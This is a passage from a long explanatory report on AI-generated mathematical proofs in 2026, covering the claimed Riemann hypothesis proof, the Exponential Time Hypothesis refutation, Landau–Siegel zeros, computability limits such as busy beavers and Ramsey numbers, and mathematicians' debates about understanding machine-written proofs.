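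On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published two much shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines and another of about 76,000. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter one and found no errors. These versions make it even less likely that the result depends on an obscure fault in the original files. They also show that most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, so the length of an AI's proof is a poor measure of the theorem's difficulty.

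Experts now broadly accept the theorem, but few claim to understand the proof. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, James Maynard of Oxford put the chance that the proof was correct at "98 or 99 percent" before the checks were finished. Root.cz reported on 1 December that critics had raised points of terminology and technique but documented no serious error. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In December the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the rules date from before AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

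The company Axiom says that the method also works for the zeta functions of whole families of number systems, an extension announced on 29 November. This extension is less secure because its Lean code, although it compiles, takes three published theorems as axioms, and nobody has yet confirmed that the Lean versions match the published statements.

### Masullo's draft

Hours after Alpöge's note appeared, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost twelve years without AI, partly because he did not trust AI companies with his ideas. The draft aims to prove the hypothesis for a family of functions that includes all the Dirichlet L-functions. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad,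 had planned to spend another year on it. They released it early because they feared that staying silent would reinforce the idea that creative work now requires AI.

Conrad called the argument credible and without major gaps. But on page 522 of the draft, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, and he said the draft was not fit for submission. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

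McBurnett describes a public project in which about ninety people and their coding agents then formalised the draft in Lean. They found 293 statements that are false as printed. Many such errors could be slips that the author can correct. A more serious problem is that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so that step would be as hard to prove as the hypothesis. As of 30 November, Masullo had a strategy and a large body of work but no proof.

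### The record as evidence of acceleration

Masullo's twelve years and Alpöge's six weeks measure different things. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since at least 2014, and when he began in October he had an internal AI model, new results from OpenAI and a thorough knowledge of the field. The six weeks cover only his final effort, and we can't tell from the dates how much computing it used.

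The published successes are also a selected sample. The table shows how often the companies reported what their systems had attempted.

| Date | Problems | Reported successes | Problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Olympiad | 4 | 6 |
| July 2025 | Olympiad | 5 | 6 |
| February 2026 | First Proof | at least 5, by OpenAI's estimate | 10 |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit-distance problem | 1 | not stated |
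| August 2026 | OpenAI's ten results | 10 | not stated |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's large release | 372 groups of results | about 4,000 |

The October figures give about one group of results for every 11 problems. This is only a rough success rate, because a group may contain several solutions and some contain only partial progress. If the failed attempts used as much computing as the successful ones, each group took about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro including failures, rather than three. The rate is still well above that of AlphaProof Nexus, which had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, but OpenAI chose its own problems and they may have been easier.

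Some of the progress comes from greater spending on computing. Claude's August result on zeta zeros took 31 million tokens, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion, over 4,000 times as many. A company that increases its budget this much should expect to solve harder problems even with the same models. The October release suggests that the models also improved, since single agents produced hundreds of results with a modest amount of computing. Cost per result would be the best measure of acceleration, but the companies have published too little to calculate it over time.

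The systems also rely heavily on mathematics that people have already written. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described it as containing basically all the number theory of the past fifty years. The proof is still impressive, because nobody else had found the combination. But it is unclear how well AI systems would do on a problem that needs concepts nobody has developed. The supply of results to combine is also growing, partly because of AI. Alpöge, for example, used OpenAI's October work.

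Forecasts are harder to dismiss, since people made them before they knew the outcome. In July 2026 forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035. Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might make progress around 2050. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

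Not everyone was surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Matt Schwartz won $200 from the mathematician Daniel Litt by betting in December 2024 that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. Still, the typical forecast was wrong by years. It had been moving in the right direction, but too slowly.

Within days of the proof, betting markets put the chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. Solving one famous problem is weak evidence of when a quite different one will be solved.

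## Searches and proofs too long to carry out

Computers checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in minutes. Other proofs and searches are so long that no computer could finish them. Mathematicians have proved some of these limits, but others are only conjectures. In October 2026, AI systems apparently refuted one of the best-known of these conjectures.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

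In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own text, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

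It follows that no list of true axioms that a computer can produce settles every question of this kind. Otherwise a computer could decide any case by running the program while searching through all possible proofs for a proof that the program never stops. This is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that there is also no program that can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution.

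No general method can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on how long its proof might have to be. If a computer could calculate this limit, it could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every text up to that length. No program can decide this for any consistent system with enough arithmetic. So for any formula proposed as a limit, there are some short statements whose proofs are all longer than the formula allows.

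Gödel's methods let us write down an example: "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If the statement had a proof that short, the axioms would prove something false, and checking the proof would be enough to show this. So if the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. It then also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, which goes through every text with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and confirms that none of them proves the statement. But any such proof has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

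Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the argument in the last paragraph into a fairly short proof. According to Gödel's speed-up theorem, also from 1936, moving to a suitable stronger system shortens some proofs by more than any computable function chosen in advance. The limit therefore applies to reasoning within a fixed system, and somebody may think of a stronger system with a shorter proof. But the stronger system also has short statements whose shortest proofs are enormous, and mathematicians have to decide whether to trust its new axioms without being able to prove them from the old ones.

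The length of a proof also depends on the rules of inference. A simple counting argument shows that if n + 1 pigeons are put into n holes, at least two must share a hole. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the basic rule behind most SAT solvers, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n to reach the same conclusion.

### Gödel's letter and P versus NP

In March 1956 Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about a question that undecidability leaves open. A computer can always find out whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every text up to that length. With 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 symbols, although checking any one of them is quick. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n when the computer uses the best possible method.

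Gödel thought that if the number of steps a machine needs to decide whether a statement has a proof of length n grew only like n or n², a machine could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem.

Gödel's question is closely related to P versus NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes P as the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. NP consists of the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check efficiently. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP, with the proof as the certificate. It is also one of the hardest, since an efficient method for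 it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

Most researchers suspect that no such method exists, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it. A proof either way might change little in practice. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is efficient by this definition but useless even for n = 10. And if P and NP differ, every efficient method fails on some statements, but these need not include any that mathematicians care about.

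### The Ramsey number R(5,5)

The party puzzle in Erdős problem 183 was about Ramsey numbers. Another Ramsey number, R(5,5), concerns sets of points in which a red or blue line joins every pair. It is the smallest number of points that guarantees five whose connecting lines are all the same colour. In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo coloured the lines between 42 points without producing five such points, so R(5,5) is at least 43. In 2024 Vigleik Angeltveit and Brendan McKay proved that it is at most 46.

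To decide whether it is 43, one could try to list every way of colouring the lines joining 43 points with two colours. There are 43 × 42/2 = 903 lines, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 10²⁷². Treating colourings as the same if they differ only in the names of the points or in swapping the two colours reduces this by a factor of at most about 10⁵³. That still leaves more than 10²¹⁸, which is too many to list however much processors improve.

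Mathematicians can bound R(5,5) without listing every colouring, of which there are about 10³⁶⁹ for 50 points. Each of the 50 points has 49 lines, so at least 25 of its lines have the same colour, say red. McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski had proved, using a computer, that any 25 points contain either four joined entirely in red or five joined entirely in blue. Among the points at the other ends of the red lines, four joined in red would form a red five with the original point, and five joined in blue would already be a blue five. So R(5,5) is at most 50. Angeltveit and McKay lowered the bound to 46 by combining such restrictions with a check of a large but feasible number of cases.

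If there is a good colouring of 43 points, anyone can check it by looking at all 962,598 sets of five points. McKay and Radziszowski suspect there isn't one, because different searches kept finding the same 656 colourings of 42 points, and none of these can be extended to 43 points. Their evidence is experimental, and a proof might have to be very long, though nobody has shown that it must be.

### Busy beavers

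The busy beaver problem applies the halting problem to very small programs. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads one symbol, writes a symbol in its place, moves one cell left or right, and goes into one of a fixed number of states. The busy beaver value BB(n) is the largest number of steps an n-state machine can take, starting on a tape of 0s, and still stop.

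Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps to find out whether it ever stops. So no program can calculate BB(n) for every n, though people can find particular values. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this number is BB(5) required showing that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs forever.

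The bbchallenge collaboration, a group of mostly amateur volunteers, finished the proof in 2024 and checked it in Coq, the proof assistant that Gonthier had used for the four-colour theorem. Removing machines that were essentially duplicates left about 181 million to analyse. Programs that recognise common kinds of endless behaviour dealt with nearly all of these, but a few needed individual proofs. One machine, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after about 10⁵¹ steps. No computer could run it that far one step at a time, so the volunteers worked out rules that jump over huge numbers of steps.

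Reasoning can go much further than direct simulation. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that stops, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, was still undecided in 2025. Its behaviour comes down to a sequence that starts at 8 and multiplies by 3/2 each time, rounding down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, …

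The machine stops once there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Seven of these nine numbers are even. If odd and even numbers turn up as randomly as heads and tails in fair coin tosses, the machine almost certainly never stops, but this argument also rests on experiment.

At some larger number of states, the standard axioms of set theory are no longer enough to settle the value of BB. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a 745-state machine that stops only if those axioms contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, they cannot prove that the machine runs forever, so they cannot settle BB(745). Nobody knows the smallest number of states at which this happens.

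### Computational irreducibility

In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram proposed that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no way of predicting what they will do takes much less work than running them. His best-known example, Rule 30, produces a pattern that looks random. It starts with one black cell in a row of white ones and recolours the whole row at each step. If a cell and its right neighbour were both white, the cell takes the colour its left neighbour had. Otherwise it takes the opposite colour.

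A complicated pattern can still have a shortcut. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. The colours then follow the odd and even entries of Pascal's triangle. A person can tell these apart with a simple test on binary digits, and so can work out the colour of a cell in the billionth row on paper. In 2019, Wolfram offered prizes for answers to questions about Rule 30, including whether it has any comparable shortcut.

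The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, sounds similar. It implies, for example, that computers can solve some problems in about n³ steps but not in n², where n is the length of the input. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument by using a program that runs another program for a limited number of steps and then does the opposite. It follows that no method using far fewer than t steps can tell, for every program, whether the program stops within t steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for one particular rule, because it only concerns methods that must work for every program.

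Another objection to Wolfram's idea is that "much less work" is vague unless one specifies the computer and the allowed methods. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also showed in 2004 that some rules thought to be irreducible become predictable if one asks only about blocks of cells and ignores fine detail. Finally, mathematicians usually want to know whether something ever happens, rather than the exact state at step t. Skelet #1 shows that they can sometimes prove it doesn't happen, even for a machine they could never run for long enough. Irreducibility therefore seems best understood as a warning that shortcuts may not exist, rather than a theorem that rules them out.

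### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be given values that satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers up to three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the best earlier methods needed about 1.31ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the hypothesis that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. If true, it implies that P and NP differ, but refuting it does not show that they are equal.

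On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation. Its algorithm does more than decide whether a satisfying assignment exists. It counts them all exactly, without using random choices, for conditions with any fixed number of alternatives. Apart from less important factors, the claimed time is

2^(C × n log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c > 0. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, which Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic released its own refutation the same day.

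*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. It has three variables, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and two conditions, "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because the conditions share y, one cannot count the solutions to each separately and multiply. The paper then replaces y in the second condition with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where the number T can vary. Extending the count to such mixtures in the natural way gives 5 − 2T.

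At T = 1 the second condition becomes "z or z" and no longer involves y. Three assignments of x and y satisfy the first condition and one value of z satisfies the second, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The graph is a straight line with slope −2, so the true count, at T = 0, is 3 + 2 = 5. In larger problems the graph is a curve, and the algorithm needs its value and rates of change at several points where the problem nearly splits. OpenAI's proof has to show that all these calculations together take less than exponential time.

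Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they wrote that people should not treat their participation as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. On 7 November the news site ShiftDelete still ran the headline *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026).

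Other evidence already favours the claim. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler follow-up proofs within two days. Fortnow had not verified the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Williams told AFP, in an interview carried by The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, that he had been a prominent sceptic of the hypothesis and felt vindicated.

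### Why subexponential is not fast

Computer scientists call such an algorithm subexponential, but log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.71 for a million variables. Even if the constant C were only 1, OpenAI's bound would be about 2⁷⁰⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 200,000 digits.

If the constant C is larger, a formula needs far more variables before the bound helps. Dias and Lima calculate that the bound for general formulas would beat trying every assignment only beyond about 10³² variables if C is 2, 10¹²⁶ if C is 3, and 10³⁵¹⁷ if C is 10. OpenAI's paper does not state the constant, but Dias and Lima worked it out from the proof for formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable. They found no guaranteed gain for these formulas unless the number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, and nobody could write down a formula that large.

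Anthropic's algorithm is no more practical. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), a preprint written with Claude, reduces the estimated size at which the algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods for general 3-SAT from 2 to the power of 2.2 trillion variables to 2 to the power of 8.6 billion. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm in a broad class of similar algorithms could help below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants alone would not be enough. OpenAI cautioned that practical improvements "will require significant further research", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Models Produce Breakthrough Mathematical Proofs and Results*.

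The result also has few implications for other problems in NP. A standard way to attack one is to translate it into 3-SAT, but the translation often adds so many variables that the small saving disappears. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions problems whose solution must be a connected network. A natural description of such a network takes about n log n variables, which is already too many.

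Hundreds of papers had assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of their conclusions survive in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture, proposed by Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. For 3-SAT, this conjecture rules out a running time of 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithms are not close to that fast. ETH also implied that finding a round trip that visits every point of a planar network (one drawn without crossing lines) takes about 2^√n steps in the worst case, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The older conjecture still rules out 2^(n^0.49) steps for this problem. It is also unproven, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss what to assume if it fails.

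### Worst cases and the problems mathematicians choose

A worst-case limit concerns the hardest inputs of each size, so a particular case may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem is as hard as any in NP, but Eurasia Review reports that researchers solved it for 24,978 places in Sweden, where the number of possible routes has about 99,000 digits. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and other researchers proved in May 2004 that none is shorter, using the equivalent of about 85 years on one computer. Ruling out shorter routes took most of the work.

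Mathematicians also tend to choose problems with some structure, which gives them a chance of finding an argument. A problem's reputation may have little to do with its worst-case difficulty. Andrew Sutherland suggested to Scientific American that experts spend less time on problems they believe to be hard, so such problems can stay unsolved even if they have easy solutions. He expects language models to keep finding these solutions.

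However, the solved problems are a biased sample, because people give up on many of the others. R(5,5) and Antihydra are simple questions that nobody designed to be difficult. In 1972 John Conway showed that no program can answer every question about sequences like Antihydra's, which are produced by repeatedly multiplying a number by a fraction that depends on the number's remainder when divided by a fixed number. Antihydra could still be solved, but the solution may not carry over to similar machines.

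Worst-case limits therefore seem a poor guide to which famous conjecture will be settled next. They matter more when mathematicians want a sequence of exact values, because the later cases soon become too hard to compute. The Ramsey numbers R(3,3) and R(4,4) are 6 and 18, but R(5,5) is still unknown. Mathematicians can sometimes make progress by asking a different question. In 2023, without determining any new Ramsey number, Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe proved that for large k, R(k,k) is smaller than 4ᵏ by an exponential factor, the first exponential improvement on a bound from 1935.

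## Explaining and selecting results when proofs are cheap

Once mathematicians have a correct proof, they still want to know which idea makes it work and what else that idea could prove. They also simplify the proof, teach it to students and decide what to ask next. Someone who finds a proof by hand has usually done part of this work along the way, but an AI system can now produce a correct proof that no person has thought through.

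### Thurston against Jaffe and Quinn

In the 1990s mathematicians argued about the reverse problem, ideas that came without proofs. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn (1993) responded to physicists such as Edward Witten, who made remarkable guesses about knots and other mathematical objects but left the proofs to others. They compared proof to experiment in physics, because both show which guesses are right and often turn up something unexpected. They warned that a mathematician who claims full credit for a theorem after only outlining the argument can create a "dead area", because others gain little by filling in the details. They proposed labelling such work as conjecture and reserving a major share of the credit for whoever proves it.

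One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem, which describes the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that Thurston had never fully published the proof, and that many researchers found the claim an obstacle. Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He gave the example of beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. He also thought that the people who disliked the computer proof of the four-colour theorem mostly believed it but wanted to understand it.

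Thurston noticed that specialists in the same area can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to read in a paper of 15 or 20 pages, because the writer has to turn mental pictures into symbols and the reader has to turn the symbols back into pictures.

Thurston's early work on foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, doesn't fit Jaffe and Quinn's argument well. He proved dramatic theorems quickly and published proofs of the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject. Thurston believed that plenty of good questions remained, but newcomers found the papers hard to read and expected little credit for anything they did. So mathematicians can leave a field even when its main theorems have been proved. Both sides blamed the way mathematicians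 award credit, but reserving credit for proof would not have helped here, while giving more credit for explanation might have.

Jaffe and Quinn objected in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that Thurston had described the understanding a teacher wants to give students, and had avoided the question of whether readers can rely on published claims. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that people who quote Thurston often forget he was defending his own work. A Lean proof now meets much of Jaffe and Quinn's concern about reliability if the formal statement is right, but it does little for Thurston's concern about understanding.

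### Landau–Siegel zeros

In October 2026 mathematicians set about explaining an AI proof in number theory. It concerns quadratic characters, which give each whole number the value 1, −1 or 0 in a pattern that repeats after q numbers, where q is the conductor. For q = 4 the pattern is 1, 0, −1, 0. The L-function of a character χ is

L(s, χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number β, very slightly below 1, at which one of these functions equals 0. To rule such zeros out, mathematicians needed a constant c > 0 such that

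(1 − β) log q > c

for every quadratic character and every real zero β between 0 and 1. If c is 1/100, for example, a character with conductor near 1,000 has no zero between 0.9986 and 1.

A character sorts nearly all the primes into those with χ(p) = 1 and those with χ(p) = −1, which are equally common in the long run. If there were a Landau–Siegel zero, almost all the primes over a long range would have χ(p) = −1. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, that he and others had tried for decades to prove that this never happens.

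OpenAI's proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros came out in its large release of 6 October. *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) lists it as a nine-page manuscript dated 1 October. The theorem was redundant because, as *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Guo, 2026) points out, OpenAI's result on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis already excludes every zero above 7/8. Mathematicians still wrote new proofs. The first was either *On the OpenAI proof that Landau-Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026) or one of the others below.

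| Version | Date in 2026 | Length or main change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 October | nine pages |
| Banks | October | at least 19 pages, with an explicit constant, c = 0.003 |
| Green | by 19 October | a reformulation found in conversation with an AI model |
| Kerr | October, after Banks | a simpler proof |
| Guo | October | c = 1/100 for every q, using elementary methods |
| Barreto | by 5 November | three pages |

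On 19 October Terence Tao posted a sketch of the argument on his blog and called the version by Ben Green of Oxford "particularly elegant". Green had obtained it by talking to OpenAI's Astra model, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Jacob Pescador, Roelof van Dijk and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, then adjusted Green's version with help from Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Barreto said he had wanted to use more elementary tools and that the proof became shorter as a result.

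A small calculation shows the main idea. The character of conductor 8 gives 3 and 5 the value −1 and gives 7 the value 1. Now raise 1 + √2 to the power p and replace each coefficient by its remainder after division by p:

- For p = 3, the result is 7 + 5√2, which leaves 1 + 2√2. Since 2 and −1 differ by 3, this counts as 1 − √2.
- For p = 5, the result is 41 + 29√2, which leaves 1 + 4√2. This also counts as 1 − √2.
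- For p = 7, the result is 239 + 169√2, which leaves 1 + √2.

When χ(p) = −1, taking the pth power changes the sign of the square root. Guo takes a large family of polynomials with small whole-number coefficients and lists their values at many pairs of numbers like 1 + √2 and 1 − √2. Every prime with χ(p) = −1 makes certain combinations of these values divisible by p, which reduces the number of possible lists. If there were too many such primes, there would be fewer possible lists than polynomials, which is impossible because different polynomials always give different lists.

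To measure "too many", Guo gives each prime p the weight (log p)/p, so that all the primes up to x weigh about log x together. The primes with χ(p) = −1 then weigh at most

0.55 log x + 0.484 log q + 6.

For x = q⁷⁰ and large q, this is about 56% of the total. A zero too close to 1 would require a larger share, so no such zero exists. A sharper estimate, which Guo's sources credit to Barreto, lowers the leading share to the expected 50%.

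Besides shortening the proof, the rewrite produced explicit constants and sharper estimates. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026), which cites Banks, Green and Kerr, already extends the subject to other number systems. It is hard to say how much of this was human work. Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI model for the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck, much as he might with a human author.

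The theorem also made some older work "moot," Granville said. For example, mathematicians had shown that if Landau–Siegel zeros exist, there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2.

### A proof that people use but do not understand

The Landau–Siegel proof was probably one of the easiest to absorb, because it was short and many experts already knew the problem well. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, had a different experience with a proof by OpenAI, according to Vedomosti's *FT: математики не могут объяснить предложенное ИИ решение задач*, which relays a Financial Times article. In October he found that the proof bore directly on his research. It made his work simpler but gave no clear reason why the result is true. In late November he said it was good that somebody had solved the problem, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

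Vedomosti does not name the theorem, but the proof may be the one in OpenAI's release about the Hodge conjecture, which concerns how far polynomial equations account for certain features of geometric shapes. Which proof it is affects how much Kim can safely build on it. He can use the theorem without following its proof if Lean has checked the proof and the formal statement is right, but if nobody has formalised or followed the proof, any mistake in it passes into his own papers.

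Mathematicians have long used theorems whose proofs they haven't read. Thurston recalled learning as a student that he could cite accepted results without reading the papers behind them, but he could also find someone who would explain a result or knew where to look. Kim apparently can't find anyone like that. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October complained that AI laboratories had flooded the field with papers almost impossible for people to understand, and Kevin Buzzard said the laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

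### Declarations and replies

Mathematicians had started to organise before the October release. A working group that grew out of a conference in Leiden published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group's members include Johannes Schmitt, who had reported GPT-5's solution to an open problem the previous December. The group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to remain responsible for the correctness of their papers. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in AI-generated proofs, and it calls for public laboratories that don't depend on industry. It fears that people will choose research questions because AI can answer them rather than because experts think they matter.

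Peter Scholze, whose theorem was formalised by volunteers in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, welcomed the declaration. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he says that mathematical ideas, like children, need years to grow, and that he thinks about his own ideas without AI.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medallists published a sharper statement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely. The medallists accept that AI can speed up research, according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026). They object to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks, rather than to AI itself. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a clear sign that someone had found new methods, which others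 then studied and simplified. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* quotes them as calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also describe students and ideas as the profession's most precious resources, according to Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*.

The Landau–Siegel proofs are a partial answer to this, because they were quickly studied and simplified. But they concern one result out of 372 groups, and it attracted attention partly because so many people had tried to prove it. The medallists' worry about volume still seems reasonable, since less famous results may never be read.

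The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study makes the more modest request that results be published promptly, with details of how each was produced. Those details would help others judge what resources a result required and how much people contributed, but a list of prompts doesn't explain a proof. The Leiden group's suggestion of a human description comes closer to doing so, although neither group can compel companies to comply.

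More than 7,000 people had signed the medallists' statement by 18 September. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist himself, published his reasons for not signing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. He notes that no single person can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, and says it may likewise take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret an AI proof. The comparison is fair in terms of size, but each part of the classification had an author who understood it, and a machine-written proof may have no such author.

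The AI companies have largely left it to others to explain their results, as OpenAI did with its results on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has acknowledged that this is a strange time for mathematics, when answers often come before explanations.

Some mathematicians are glad to have the answers. Marcus du Sautoy said AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without it he would probably have died without knowing whether it was true. Ana Caraiani, Kim's supervisor at Imperial College London, considers the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. She still wants to know why results are true, and warns that AI companies could control the field.

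### Whether understanding sets the pace

If progress means correct theorems, people's understanding doesn't seem to limit it much at present. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis drew on OpenAI's October release long before mathematicians had understood it. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, later proofs can use it even if nobody has read its proof.

AI can also explain, as Kerr's conversations show, so the human part of the work may speed up. But a proof assistant's kernel can't check an explanation, and even Alpöge could not vouch for his own account of the Riemann proof. Somebody has to test an explanation by trying to use it, for instance by adapting the argument to a new case. Another AI system could try this, but its success wouldn't show that a person had understood.

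Choosing questions could become a tighter limit on research. OpenAI gave its model well-known problems from the literature, which people had already judged worth asking. The supply of such problems will last for a while, but AI systems that invent their own statements have tended to produce dull ones. Companies may eventually need people's judgement again, unless the models acquire it. People also find it hard to plan research. Thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard suggested that departments might accept research statements without future plans from job candidates, because research methods are changing so fast.

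By Thurston's measure, the pace of mathematics depends on people, because the goal is for people to understand it. OpenAI's model needed a few hours of computing for an average result, while Tao's sketch of the Landau–Siegel proof appeared 13 days after OpenAI's release. That is very fast for a problem that had resisted experts for decades, but no one could give that much attention to hundreds of results a month. There may also be fewer people who can explain proofs like this if students stop learning to solve problems that a machine can solve for them.

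In The Week's *Proof*, Dana Mackenzie offers chess as a reason for hope, since the game is more popular than ever almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion. This is a good reason to expect people to keep doing mathematics, but it doesn't show that progress in mathematics will depend on them, because chess players now use computers to find the best move.

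## What progress in mathematics implies for sciences that need physical experiments

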